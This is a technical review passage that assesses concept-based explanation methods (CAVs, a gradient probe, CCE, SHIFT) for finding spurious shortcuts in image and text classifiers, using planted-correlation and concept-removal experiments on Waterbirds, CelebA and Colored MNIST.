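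Vectors for the same concept can also lead to opposite conclusions at different layers. For the class of solid red squares, crosses had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the concept was easy to detect at both. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement across layers on a scale from 0, for an even split, to 1, for full agreement. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection. But 23% of the results on Elements and 14% on ImageNet scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

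A CAV's score can also depend on where the concept appears in the pictures used to learn it. A CAV learned from pictures with stripes on the left represents stripes in that position, so it may score differently from one learned from stripes on the right. This affects layers that still keep information about position, but not those after the network has averaged over all positions, as a ResNet does just before its final layer.

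The quality of the directions can differ systematically between spurious and intrinsic concepts. When Nicolson and colleagues learned CAVs for a skin cancer classifier, those for possible artefacts, such as rulers and dark corners, were 80% to 90% accurate. Those for medical features, such as irregular streaks, were only 60% to 75% accurate, and less when random pictures were the negative examples. Ranking a ruler against irregular streaks by their gradient scores would therefore compare a fairly accurate direction with a much less accurate one.

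## Controlled experiments in which the cause of the errors is known

A high score can come from a planted shortcut or from an intrinsic concept that is often faint or hidden. To find out how often a method identifies the right cause, researchers train a model on data with a spurious feature they chose, then check whether the method finds it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a simple example that used pictures of dogs, ships and cars, with a patch added to some of the dogs in training. As the share of patched dogs grew, the classifier did worse on dogs without the patch and on ships with it. The misclassified dogs are false negatives for "dog" and most of the misclassified ships are false positives, and the patch explains both kinds of error.

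Planting a correlation does not guarantee that the model will use it. Bell and colleagues built a dataset of animals and plants in which the continent was the spurious feature, but found that a network could hardly predict the continent from the pictures, so a method that did not name the continent would be right. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, therefore first tested whether their models had learned the planted correlations. They trained sound classifiers on five planted pairs, such as applause with laughter, and counted a shortcut as learned only if accuracy fell significantly when the accompanying sound was absent. Four of the five classifiers met this criterion. The fifth recognised dogs equally well with and without a ticking clock, so they used it as a control.

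A control model that doesn't rely on water matters because a method might identify water as a cause of errors for every bird classifier. The two main tests of gradient methods both include a control model, but the test of the gradient probe includes one for only one of its three datasets.

### Whether the planted feature gets its own concept

The gradient probe can flag only concepts in the bank, so Vitry and colleagues first checked whether the NMF directions included the background or the colour. They repeated this check for many patch sizes and numbers of concepts.

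The Waterbirds experiment used outlines of the birds to calculate how much of each concept's most strongly activating patches was background. A concept counted as aligned with the spurious feature if this share was at least 85%. A background concept appeared reliably, and the highest share varied little between runs, with a standard error below 2%.

This test is fairly easy to pass. A crop of 50 pixels can miss the bird completely, and the bank of ten concepts has to represent those crops too. A network that recognised backgrounds but ignored them when choosing a class might well also produce a background concept. Vitry and colleagues did not train a Waterbirds network without the correlation for comparison.

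The Colored MNIST experiment compared biased networks with networks trained on digits with random colours. It estimated a direction for colour and measured its cosine similarity to each concept, counting 0.55 or more as aligned. (The score threshold is also 0.55 but is a different quantity.) In biased networks, the best-aligned concept had an average similarity of at least 0.6 at every setting. In networks trained on random colours, the concepts aligned only weakly with the colour direction. The concept bank therefore reflects something about what the network learned, at least for a small network and an artificial cue.

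The results were best with nine or more concepts and patches of at most eight pixels. The later experiments used eight concepts as a compromise between the quality of the results and interpretability.

### How the score tracks the planted feature

On Waterbirds, concepts with higher interaction scores had more background in their patches. Vitry and colleagues based their threshold on an average of more than 80% background, so some flagged concepts could still fall below the 85% they required for alignment.

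The patches show that the most common concept flagged for "landbird" was dense vegetation, for which the image-labelling model NOVIC suggested "bamboo" and "phyllostachys", a genus of bamboo. The most common one for "waterbird" was open water, with labels such as "wave" and "gray whale". Two rarer concepts mixed the background with the bird, so removing either could also remove part of the bird. An autumn foliage concept, which appeared in about half of the runs, included a bird's wing that looked like leaves. A coastline concept, which appeared in about a fifth of the runs, often responded to the edge between a bird and the sea.

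On Colored MNIST, scores tracked alignment with colour less closely. Concepts with low scores ranged from poorly to well aligned, so a low score was weak evidence that a concept was harmless. Alignment became consistent only at scores of around 0.7, where every concept had a similarity above 0.4 and the average similarity exceeded 0.55. This supports a stricter score threshold than the 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues took from Waterbirds and used everywhere.

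The score also levelled off at large step sizes on Colored MNIST. The algebra of a linear final layer explains such a plateau for two classes, but Colored MNIST has ten. The paper reports no sweep of step sizes on its other datasets.

### Correlation with the true feature

A separate test used labels for the spurious feature, which the method is not given. Vitry and colleagues recorded whether each concept was active in each test picture and compared this with the true background, gender or colour. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which for two yes-or-no variables is the ordinary correlation. It is 0 if the variables are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The researchers averaged the absolute values of only the statistically significant coefficients.

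| Training data | Audit set | Concepts flagged per model | Mean MCC, flagged | Mean MCC, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Biased | 4.3 | 0.389 | 0.154 |
| CelebA | Biased | 3.2 | 0.163 | 0.124 |
| Colored MNIST, biased | Biased | 4.9 | 0.418 | 0.261 |
| Colored MNIST, biased | Unbiased | 5.7 | 0.399 | 0.156 |
| Colored MNIST, biased | Shifted | 2.7 | 0.479 | 0.140 |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased | Biased | 1.4 | 0.027 | 0.046 |
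| Colored MNIST, unbiased | Unbiased | 2.1 | 0.038 | 0.043 |

"Biased" audit sets have the same correlation as the biased training data, "unbiased" ones have none, and "shifted" ones pair the digits with different colours. (The Waterbirds audit set may in fact be balanced, if it comes from the standard validation split.)

The Waterbirds result is good but far from perfect. Half of the test pictures have water backgrounds. If a concept were also active in half of the test pictures, its activity would match the background in 69% of them at an MCC of 0.389 and in 58% at an MCC of 0.154. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), although the test treats several concepts from the same network as independent.

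Vitry and colleagues also report that 97.7% of the flagged concepts on Waterbirds (42 of 43, across ten models) had a significant correlation with the background. However, 79% of the other pairs were significant too. In a test set of several thousand pictures, even a correlation of 0.03 is significant, so the size of the coefficients is more informative.

Taking absolute values discards a useful check. In a non-negative bank, an active concept is present and an inactive one is absent, so the sign has meaning, although Vitry and colleagues argue that for NMF concepts it has none. A concept flagged as spurious support for "waterbird" should be more common in pictures with water. One that was more common on land would count against the method, but in the published averages both count as successes.

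In the Colored MNIST rows, flagged concepts stood out least when the audit set had the same correlation as the training set, and most when its colours were shifted. The first result fits the method's need for errors that break the correlation. The comparison is also easier on this dataset because the "other pairs" include flagged concepts matched with the wrong colours, such as a concept for red matched with blue, where no relationship is expected.

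Each of the ten digits had its own planted colour, so a complete audit should flag at least ten concepts. On average, the method flagged only 4.9, 5.7 and 2.7. Unless a single concept stood for several colours, it missed at least four of the ten colours on average, and at least seven with the shifted audit set.

The concepts it did flag were usually right, and NOVIC's top five labels for them regularly included the colour planted for that digit. The clearest omission was for the digit 9, which was grey in training. No run flagged a concept for it with any audit set. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network treats grey as the default and encodes it only weakly. If a network recognises grey by the absence of other colours, a method that looks for concepts becoming active will detect little.

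### Networks with no planted correlation

The unbiased networks on Colored MNIST are the only controls for the interaction score. Vitry and colleagues found no strong relationship between the score and colour alignment in these networks, and no concept scored above 0.7. They conclude that the method does not indicate a bias when the network has not learned one.

That conclusion holds for a threshold of 0.7, but the threshold used was 0.55. At 0.55, the method flagged an average of 1.4 concepts per unbiased network with the biased audit set and 2.1 with the unbiased audit set. These concepts had almost no correlation with colour, and on average less than the unflagged concepts, so they were false alarms with respect to the planted feature.

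The number of flagged concepts is a poor guide to whether a network is biased. A biased network audited with shifted colours had 2.7 flagged concepts on average, with a spread of 1.1 between runs. The unbiased network with the unbiased audit set had an average of 2.1 and a spread of 1.7. It would help an analyst to look at the patches, because a concept that showed part of a digit rather than a colour would raise doubts.

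A threshold of 0.7 would have removed every false alarm in these controls, but it would also have missed more real shortcuts, and nobody has reported how many. It is also unclear whether 0.7 is high enough to prevent false alarms elsewhere. For the example waterbird classifier that used only webbed feet, selection alone gave the feet a score of about 0.74. A control on Waterbirds would be easy to run by training the same network with each bird equally often on both backgrounds and checking what the method flags.

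### CelebA as the test of transfer

Vitry and colleagues chose their settings on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, so good results there partly reflect tuning. They reused the Waterbirds settings for CelebA, so that experiment is the closest of the three to auditing an unfamiliar classifier.

The flagged concepts matched the planted feature only weakly. Their mean correlation with gender was 0.163, compared with 0.124 for other pairs. The difference was significant (p = 0.010) but small, and no concept had an MCC above 0.4.

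The network probably did not ignore gender. Bell and colleagues estimated how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious feature. They compared an ordinary network with one trained to give small groups more weight, and measured how much better the second predicted the labels in the worst group. On their logarithmic scale, CelebA scored 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and Colored MNIST 0.80. They used different networks and data splits, but the order suggests that gender is a strong cue in CelebA.

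The patch galleries give a better explanation. For "not blond", the flagged concepts included:

- lips and facial hair
- eyes, with labels such as "make up" and "eyeshadow"
- foreheads and hairlines
- dark hair
- dark or strongly coloured backgrounds

For "blond", a common concept showed long blond hair. Patches of 50 pixels had evidently split gender into parts. Lipstick, eye make-up and hair length each give some information about gender, but none matches it closely. The background concept had one of the better correlations (MCC 0.318), although it appeared in only some runs.

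The coefficient's maximum also depends on how common each variable is. Suppose 40% of pictures show men and a concept is active in 10% of all pictures, every one of them of a man. Its MCC would be only 0.41, because the concept is inactive in most pictures of men. One would therefore expect low MCCs from a set of partial cues, even if the classifier relied on all of them.

The hair concepts are harder to defend as biases. Blond hair defines the class "blond", and a concept that contains only dark hair looks like ordinary evidence for "not blond". Vitry and colleagues suggest that the blond concept may capture length or shape rather than colour. They call the dark-hair concept ambiguous, but infer that it encodes bias because worst-group accuracy rose when they suppressed the flagged concepts together. The method may instead have flagged an intrinsic concept, as the selection effect would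 predict, because the classifier is likely to miss a blond person whose hair looks dark in the photograph.

The galleries don't show whether the "blond" concept represents the colour or the length of hair, because both appear in the same patches. Pictures of short blond hair and long dark hair could settle this. If the concept was active mainly for short blond hair, it represents colour, and if mainly for long dark hair, length. The CelebA results so far show that the settings transfer well enough to find features related to gender, but not well enough for an analyst to treat every flagged concept as spurious.

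### Twenty planted correlations

Abid and colleagues ran the most extensive earlier test in 2022. They evaluated CCE, their method of searching for a small set of concept changes that would correct an error. The test used photographs of cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants, labelled by setting and by the other objects present. In each of 20 scenarios, one class appeared in training only with one particular setting or object, such as dogs only with snow or cats only with keyboards.

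For each scenario, they trained a classifier on 750 pictures and collected 50 pictures that it misclassified, all showing the affected animal without its companion. They ran CCE on each of these 50 pictures separately and checked whether the companion ranked among the top three of 168 concepts. They call the share of successes precision at 3.

They trained only the final layer of a ResNet-18, so every scenario used the same activations and concept directions, and only that layer's weights could hold the planted correlation. This makes the experiment clean, but the problem is easier than one in which the correlation has also shaped earlier layers.

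The classifiers appeared to learn the correlations. In all 20 scenarios, accuracy was lower without the companion, by an average of 32 percentage points. It fell from 76% to 12% for dogs and snow, but only from 82% to 72% for elephants and buildings, a drop that could be due to chance with 50 pictures of each kind.

| Method | Precision at 3 | Median rank of the planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 0.95 | 1.85 |
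| CCE, one concept at a time | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 0.73 | 4.63 |
| CCE on control models | 0.04 | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 82.65 |
| Raw derivative | 0.003 | 76.5 |

The ranks are averages over the scenarios. CoCoX is an earlier method that also searches for concept changes. Its published code did not include the algorithm, so Abid and colleagues wrote their own version. They chose the missing settings and left out a step that selects concepts for each class, so the original might have done better.

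The joint search has only a small advantage over testing one concept at a time, and most of it comes from one scenario. For dogs and chairs, the joint search succeeded on 98% of the pictures and the simpler version on 36%. In the other 19 scenarios, their average success rates were 94.3% and 93.6%. Across all 20, the simpler version was ahead in seven, behind in six and level in seven. The joint search therefore adds little when there is a single strong cause.

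The control models were trained on animals in mixed settings, and CCE examined the same pictures. In 17 scenarios it never put the companion in the top three. In the other three, it did so for water with birds (66% of pictures), horses with dogs (50%) and cabinets with cats (18%). The average over all 20 scenarios is 7%, slightly more than the 4% in the summary. The control classifier may associate birds with water even without a planted correlation, or the directions for "water" and "bird" may overlap. Finding water in the bird scenario is therefore weaker evidence that CCE detects the planted correlation than finding snow in the dog scenario, where the control figure was zero. The control may also have classified many of these pictures correctly, which would leave CCE few errors to explain.

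Even when CCE ranks the spurious concept in its top three, an analyst still has to rule out the other two. Abid and colleagues chose three because the first two places sometimes went to the intrinsic concepts "muzzle" and "dog", and strengthening these would also help to correct the error. CCE identifies concepts that would change the prediction, whether they are spurious or intrinsic. The interaction score is meant to separate the two kinds, so results from the two tests are not directly comparable.

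### Why the raw derivative failed

The raw derivative in the table is TCAV's sensitivity. Its failure is puzzling because only a linear layer followed the activations, and the derivative of a linear layer exactly predicts how a change in the activations changes the layer's output. Part of the explanation can be inferred from Abid and colleagues' description of their baselines.

Let $v_k$ be the final layer's weights for class $k$ and $c_i$ the direction of concept $i$. The slope of the true class $y$'s score along $c_i$ is $v_y \cdot c_i$, which ignores the other classes. Suppose that a unit of snow raises the score for "dog" by 1 and lowers the score for "cat" by 3, while a unit of muzzle raises both by 2. Muzzle has the steeper slope for "dog", but only adding snow would help correct the classifier when it mistakes a dog for a cat.

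That slope is also identical for every picture in a scenario, so the planted concept would be in the top three for all 50 or for none. The average over 20 scenarios would have to be a multiple of 0.05. A result of 0.003 means about three successes in 1,000 pictures, which suggests that Abid and colleagues took the derivative of the probability instead:

$$\nabla p_y(a) \cdot c_i = p_y \Big(v_y - \sum_k p_k v_k\Big) \cdot c_i$$

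This version compares the true class with its competitors, weighted by their current probabilities, but it still measures only the effect of a tiny step. If the classifier is confident that an image of a dog shows a cat, the slope depends almost entirely on how those two classes compare. A concept that changed the prediction from "cat" to "bear" could therefore rank highly, even though a full step would show that "dog" had gained little.

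The methods also differ in step size. Testing one concept at a time moves each concept by $d_i^{\max}$, the largest amount observed, while the raw derivative uses the same step length for every concept. If snow has a slope of 0.5 and can increase by 6 units, it can change the score by 3. A concept with a slope of 1 and a range of 1 can change the score by only 1, but the derivative ranks this second concept higher. With two classes, the methods would differ only in step size, so testing one concept at a time would rank concepts by slope times $d_i^{\max}$ and the derivative would rank them by slope alone.

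Scale and competition seem unlikely to account for the whole gap, because they would have to push the planted concept from second place to about 76th, close to where a random ranking would put it. Abid and colleagues did not report the ranges of their concepts or test a derivative multiplied by $d_i^{\max}$, so the size of each effect is unknown, and the implementation may also have a problem.

They do note that the derivative was not designed to rank concepts on a single input. The result is a reason not to rank concepts by unscaled slopes, but it is not evidence against gradients in general, since CCE follows gradients throughout its search.

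### Weak, combined and missing causes

A companion that appears in every training picture of a class is an extreme case. Abid and colleagues also varied the share of pictures that contained the companion, and CCE still identified it in most scenarios when that share was about 20% or higher. The gradient probe has no comparable test, because all its biased training sets had a correlation of 0.95.

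The kind of cue probably matters as well as its strength. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) introduces a dataset of clothing pasted onto photographs, with a coloured patch, a background or a tint over the whole picture as the planted cue. Each cue matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. Running the gradient probe on this dataset could show whether the weak result on CelebA is due to the kind of cue or its strength. If the probe found patches and backgrounds but missed tints of the same strength, the problem would be that tints have no specific location in the image.

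Errors with several causes have received much less attention. In one experiment, Abid and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 images of dogs with water and 50 with beds. For a misclassified dog already in water, testing one concept at a time still recommended adding water. The joint search gave water a lower score because its bounds rule out adding a concept that is already present. They show this only in selected examples and give no success rate. The interaction score averages over all of a class's errors, so a cause behind a tenth of them would usually score too low to pass the threshold. One remedy is to group the errors first, as Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) do in *CB-SLICE*. They group errors that share a pattern of mistaken concepts, then look for the concepts that characterise each group.

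Planted experiments also tend to rely on the correct concept being among the candidates. When Abid and colleagues removed the planted concept from CCE's library, the search still returned related concepts in most scenarios. For dogs and beds, it returned sofas, bedclothes and headboards. For dogs and snow, the top five were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. Only mountain is much of a hint of snow, and a user who did not already know the answer might have suspected roads instead.

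Some of the hints may not mean what their names suggest. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) inspected the library as later researchers distributed it and found that 27 of the 170 concepts were mislabelled. None of the 27 was a planted companion, so the main result stands. But mislabelled concepts such as "inside arm" and "faucet" appear among the top five in seven of the 20 scenarios with the companion removed. Abid and colleagues' accuracy threshold had eliminated only two of the 27, since a classifier can learn a wrong label accurately.

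A larger library does not fully solve the problem either. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) describes a test using pictures of vehicles with planted tags. When the library held twelve relevant concepts, several methods ranked the tag's importance correctly across three models, but explanations became unreliable as irrelevant animal concepts were added.

Tokas and colleagues tested how ordinary concepts score when the real cause is missing from the set of concepts being tested. They planted a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training pictures and trained a classifier at each of 11 levels. As a classifier relied more on the block, its reliance on ordinary concepts should have fallen. TCAV's scores did not follow this pattern. The correlation was 0.27 on CelebA and −0.42 on a collection of everyday scenes, and neither was significant. Their own method,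 which hides the part of a picture that shows a concept, reached 0.85 and 0.82. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV because its usual score counts how often a slope is positive, and so need not shrink as the slopes do. Still, an analyst whose library lacked the block could not have told from the TCAV scores that something else was driving the predictions.

Experimenters know only the causes they planted. In the sound experiments, Bolaños and colleagues made sure that the clean recordings of applause contained no laughter. Their method, which does not use gradients, still reported "crowd noise" for the clean classifier, and 21 of the 30 recordings it had analysed had crowd-related labels. A planted test counts this as a false alarm, but the classifier may well have been using crowd noise.

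## Intervention experiments: removing the suspected concepts

A concept can match a planted feature closely and still have little to do with a classifier's errors. Experimenters therefore remove the concept and check whether the classifier makes fewer errors. For example, the concepts that Vitry and colleagues flagged with the gradient probe matched the planted feature best on Colored MNIST and worst on CelebA. Yet removing them improved the CelebA classifier but not the Colored MNIST one.

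### What a removal changes besides the concept

Suppose each activation has only two entries, and the direction for webbed feet is (1, 0) and the direction for water is (0.6, 0.8). An image of a waterbird on land, with two units of webbed feet and no water, has the activation (2, 0). Projecting out the water direction, the usual way of removing a concept, changes this to (1.28, −0.96). The first entry, which held the evidence of webbed feet, has shrunk by more than a third, even though the image contained no water.

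Removing any concept discards information, so the control must remove the same number of randomly chosen concepts and otherwise treat the activations identically.

A removal can also make a classifier more likely to choose one class. If an experimenter deletes something that supports "landbird" in every picture, accuracy rises for all waterbirds and falls for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy may then improve even though the classifier relies on the background as much as before. Adding a constant to the waterbird score would have the same effect. Per-group accuracies can reveal this shift, because a classifier that relies less on water should lose some accuracy on waterbirds that are on water.

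A removal that changes nothing is weak evidence that a concept is harmless, since another concept may substitute for it.

### Subtracting the flagged concepts

The gradient probe has a separate concept bank for each class, but a removal must work on inputs whose class is unknown. Vitry and colleagues therefore merge the banks into one, $W_{\text{merged}}$, and group together directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The set $B$ contains every concept that scored above 0.55 for any class. For a new input with activation $a$, they compute the coefficients $u$ in the merged bank, subtract the flagged concepts, and stretch the result back to its original length:

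$$a_{\text{sup}} = a - \sum_{k \in B} u_k w_k, \qquad a_{\text{rsc}} = a_{\text{sup}}\, \frac{\lVert a \rVert_2}{\lVert a_{\text{sup}} \rVert_2}$$

The final layer then classifies $a_{\text{rsc}}$. No weights change.

When concepts overlap, subtraction removes less of the other concepts than projection does. For the waterbird on land, the non-negative fit gives coefficients of 2 for feet and 0 for water, so subtracting water leaves the activation at (2, 0). This advantage is lost if NMF has merged the bird and the sea into one direction in the bank, because subtracting that direction removes both.

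With a linear final layer, rescaling the activation by a positive number can change the predicted class only through the layer's bias terms, the constants it adds to each class score. In the toy classifier, removing bamboo changes the gull's activation from (2, 0, 1.5, 1) to (2, 0, 0, 1), which already gives the prediction "waterbird". Rescaling then multiplies the activation by 1.2, which raises the total from +2 to +2.4 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Rescaling is riskiest for a picture that consists almost entirely of flagged concepts, because it magnifies a small and possibly meaningless remainder.

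The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Training data | Audit set | Nothing removed | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Biased | 45.9 | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA | Biased | 43.4 | 53.8 ± 4.1 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |
| Colored MNIST, biased | Biased | 31.2 | 23.0 ± 12.5 | 11.1 ± 9.5 |
| Colored MNIST, biased | Unbiased | 31.2 | 15.0 ± 12.8 | 4.6 ± 7.0 |
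| Colored MNIST, biased | Shifted | 31.2 | 30.4 ± 7.1 | 19.1 ± 10.4 |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased | Biased | 88.3 | 82.4 ± 8.1 | 79.3 ± 10.4 |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased | Unbiased | 88.3 | 75.5 ± 20.2 | 81.5 ± 5.8 |

The paper describes the spreads as standard errors, but they are evidently standard deviations. The standard error of ten percentages with a mean of 45.4 cannot exceed about 16.6, but the table lists 17.9.

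### Waterbirds and CelebA

The Waterbirds result is the strongest evidence for the gradient probe. Removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 percentage points, while removing random ones lowered it slightly. The gap is almost seven standard errors if the runs are independent. It may understate the effect because the random sets could also contain flagged concepts. The merged bank has at most 20 concepts, of which about four were flagged, so a random set of four would contain about one flagged concept on average.

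The other accuracies suggest that the classifier came to rely less on the background. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes rose from 69.1% to 77.6%. If that class is waterbirds, half of which are on land, and the worst group is waterbirds on land, then accuracy on waterbirds on water must have fallen from about 92.3% to 91.4%. A classifier that had simply become more likely to predict "waterbird" would have improved on both groups.

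Overall accuracy is less informative. It rose from 82.1% to 86.4% when Vitry and colleagues removed the flagged concepts, but also to 84.8% when they removed random ones. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 3.5 to 1 in the standard validation set. If the test set is similar, the random removals probably shifted predictions towards "landbird", which would raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on waterbirds.

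On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 10.4 points, which means the network correctly classified about 19 more of the 180 blond men in the test set. This is a clear improvement over the unmodified network, but not over random removal. The random results varied so much that the 8.4-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

The gain may also have little to do with gender. Accuracy on the class "blond" rose by 5.1 points, but blond men make up at most about 12% of that class, so their improvement accounts for no more than 1.3 points. Blond women must have improved too, although the correlation already favoured them. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 95.3% to 94.9%. These changes would be expected if the removal had made the classifier more likely to predict "blond", which is plausible because most of the kinds of concept the probe flagged supported "not blond". A useful control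 would be to raise the blond score by a constant until overall accuracy fell by the same amount, and then compare the results for blond men.

### Colored MNIST

Removing the flagged concepts never improved worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST. It made almost no difference with the shifted audit set and halved the accuracy with the unbiased one. Vitry and colleagues report only "mixed results" for this dataset in the proceedings version, and the figures are in an appendix to the extended version.

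Removing random concepts did more damage than removing the flagged ones in all three cases, so the flagged concepts were less important to correct predictions than average. The losses also grew with the number of concepts removed, which was smallest for the shifted audit set and largest for the unbiased one.

Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and digit shape share directions in the concept bank, so that deleting a colour also deletes part of a shape. Incomplete removal could be another reason, since the probe flagged too few concepts to cover all ten planted colours. If the removal deletes red but not cyan, the colour of a cyan 1 still misleadingly supports whichever digit was usually cyan, and the classifier may have become worse at recognising the shape of a 1.

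The networks trained without a colour correlation had nothing to correct, and removal made them worse. Accuracy in the worst group fell by an average of 6 to 13 points, although overall accuracy fell by less than two. With the unbiased audit set, removing flagged concepts was on average more harmful than removing random ones, but the results varied too much to be sure which was worse. An analyst who applied the procedure automatically to a sound classifier could therefore damage it.

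### Retraining with group labels

Methods that retrain a network do much better if someone has labelled the spurious feature. For comparison, Vitry and colleagues quote figures that Kirichenko and colleagues collected for three such methods:

- Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network, then trains a second one that gives more weight to the first network's errors. It needs group labels only for validation.
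- Group DRO gives more weight during training to whichever groups have the highest loss. It needs group labels for both training and validation.
- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, on data in which all groups are the same size.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient probe and removal | 63.8 | 53.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 |
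| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 |

The Waterbirds comparison is uneven because the quoted results come from ResNet-50, a larger network than the ResNet-18 used for the gradient probe. The starting points also differ a lot, with ordinary training giving 60.0% in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, 74.9% in the background-swapping study, and 45.9% here. Removing the suspected concepts therefore brought an unusually weak classifier to about the level that other researchers reached with no correction.

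DFR changes only the final layer, so its result is further evidence that a biased network's activations can still contain the information needed to recognise the birds. If the same is true of the ResNet-18, the removal procedure missed much of the possible improvement.

### Making the change permanent

Xiong and colleagues change the network's weights instead of editing each activation as it passes through. Their method, CBM-HNMU, first trains a simple bottleneck model to imitate the network on classes that the network often confuses. For each of these classes, it sets the weights of the flagged concepts to zero in the bottleneck model. It then uses distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, to update the original network. The network learns to reproduce the edited bottleneck model's predictions for the confused classes and the predictions of a frozen copy of itself for all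 others.

Accuracy rose in all 24 reported combinations of network and dataset. The largest gain was 2.64 points, from 80.92% to 83.56% for one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The average gain for each of the six networks was about one point. These are overall accuracies on ordinary test sets, so they do not show whether the networks would do better on data where a spurious correlation no longer holds.

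Xiong and colleagues also ran the procedure with randomly chosen concepts, for two networks and three datasets. Removing random concepts improved accuracy over the original networks in all six cases, by 0.30 points on average. Removing the concepts chosen by gradient improved it by 0.72 points on average, so about two fifths of that gain did not depend on which concepts they removed.

Distillation probably accounts for that share. It trains the network for ten more rounds on the validation pictures, with targets that draw on CLIP's separate training on images. Two other results support this explanation. For one network on a dataset of flowers, zeroing the weights raised the bottleneck model's accuracy by only 0.12 points, but the network gained 1.08 points after distillation. Of the flower pictures that three networks newly classified correctly, 26% to 45% did not involve any of the classes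 whose concepts had changed. Distilling the bottleneck model without removing anything would show how much the removal contributes.

The way Xiong and colleagues chose the number of concepts to remove may also have inflated the gains. The number varied by dataset, and they took the best value from several experiments. The random control used the same settings, which might not have been the best for random concepts.

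In one of their examples, the network had mistaken a sword lily for a bougainvillea, and the method removed the phrase "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". (A spadix is a fleshy spike of tiny flowers.) After distillation, the importance of the matching visual concept fell from 0.11 to 0.05, and the network classified the picture correctly. They drew such examples only from pictures the procedure had corrected.

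To check whether people would also find the removed concepts misleading, they recruited 30 paid volunteers without specialist knowledge. For each pair of confused classes, they sorted the pictures into ten clusters and showed the volunteers one picture from each, together with a removed concept. The volunteers rated how well the concept served as a cue for the true class, for the wrong class, and as a cue shared by both. All three average ratings were above 0.5 on a scale normalised to 0–1, and the first two were nearly equal.

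Xiong and colleagues conclude that the method finds the cues that mislead both people and networks. The ratings support the view that the concepts are ambiguous, but the volunteers did not rate concepts that the method had kept, and those might have seemed equally ambiguous. A feature that two flowers really share also differs from a spurious one, because it belongs to both classes and does not help to tell them apart.

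### A person decides what to delete

All the removals so far use an automatic score to decide which concepts are harmful. SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses gradients only to produce a shortlist. They tested it on a classifier that told professors from nurses using short professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so an audit set with the same correlation would have given the gradient probe no informative errors.

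SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still switched off.

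The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The first step produced 67 features. Marks and colleagues interpreted each one by looking at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

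| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 SAE features removed, chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

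Concept bottleneck probing, a competing method, classifies a text only by its similarity to a list of concepts. The two rows "chosen with labels" give results after removing whatever contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data, which SHIFT never uses.

Because the four groups are equally large, the side effects can also be worked out from the table. For male professors and female nurses, the groups that had benefited from the correlation, SHIFT lowered accuracy from about 99% to about 93%, and retraining brought it to 95%. For female professors and male nurses, SHIFT raised accuracy from about 25% to about 85%, and retraining brought it to 91%. SHIFT alone raised overall accuracy on profession by 27 points, which a loss of capacity would not do.

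SHIFT depends heavily on interpretable units, as a comparison with neurons shows. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version that used neurons because they could interpret hardly any of the neurons. Even when labels were used to choose which neurons to remove, removing 55 of them was much less effective than removing 55 SAE features.

Judging the features by hand was somewhat easier in this experiment than it would be in practice, because the people who inspected them had built the dataset and knew that gender was the planted signal. Someone without that knowledge would have to decide whether a feature for hospital names, for example, is a legitimate sign that a person is a nurse or an accident of the data.

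### Replacing the person with a language model

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of how well an SAE separates concepts. They train a linear classifier on biased data and score each SAE feature by

$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar f_{\text{pos}} - \bar f_{\text{neg}})$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction, $P$ the classifier's weight vector, and the bars denote the feature's average activity on positive and negative examples. A feature that is equally active in both classes therefore scores zero, however strongly the classifier would respond to it.

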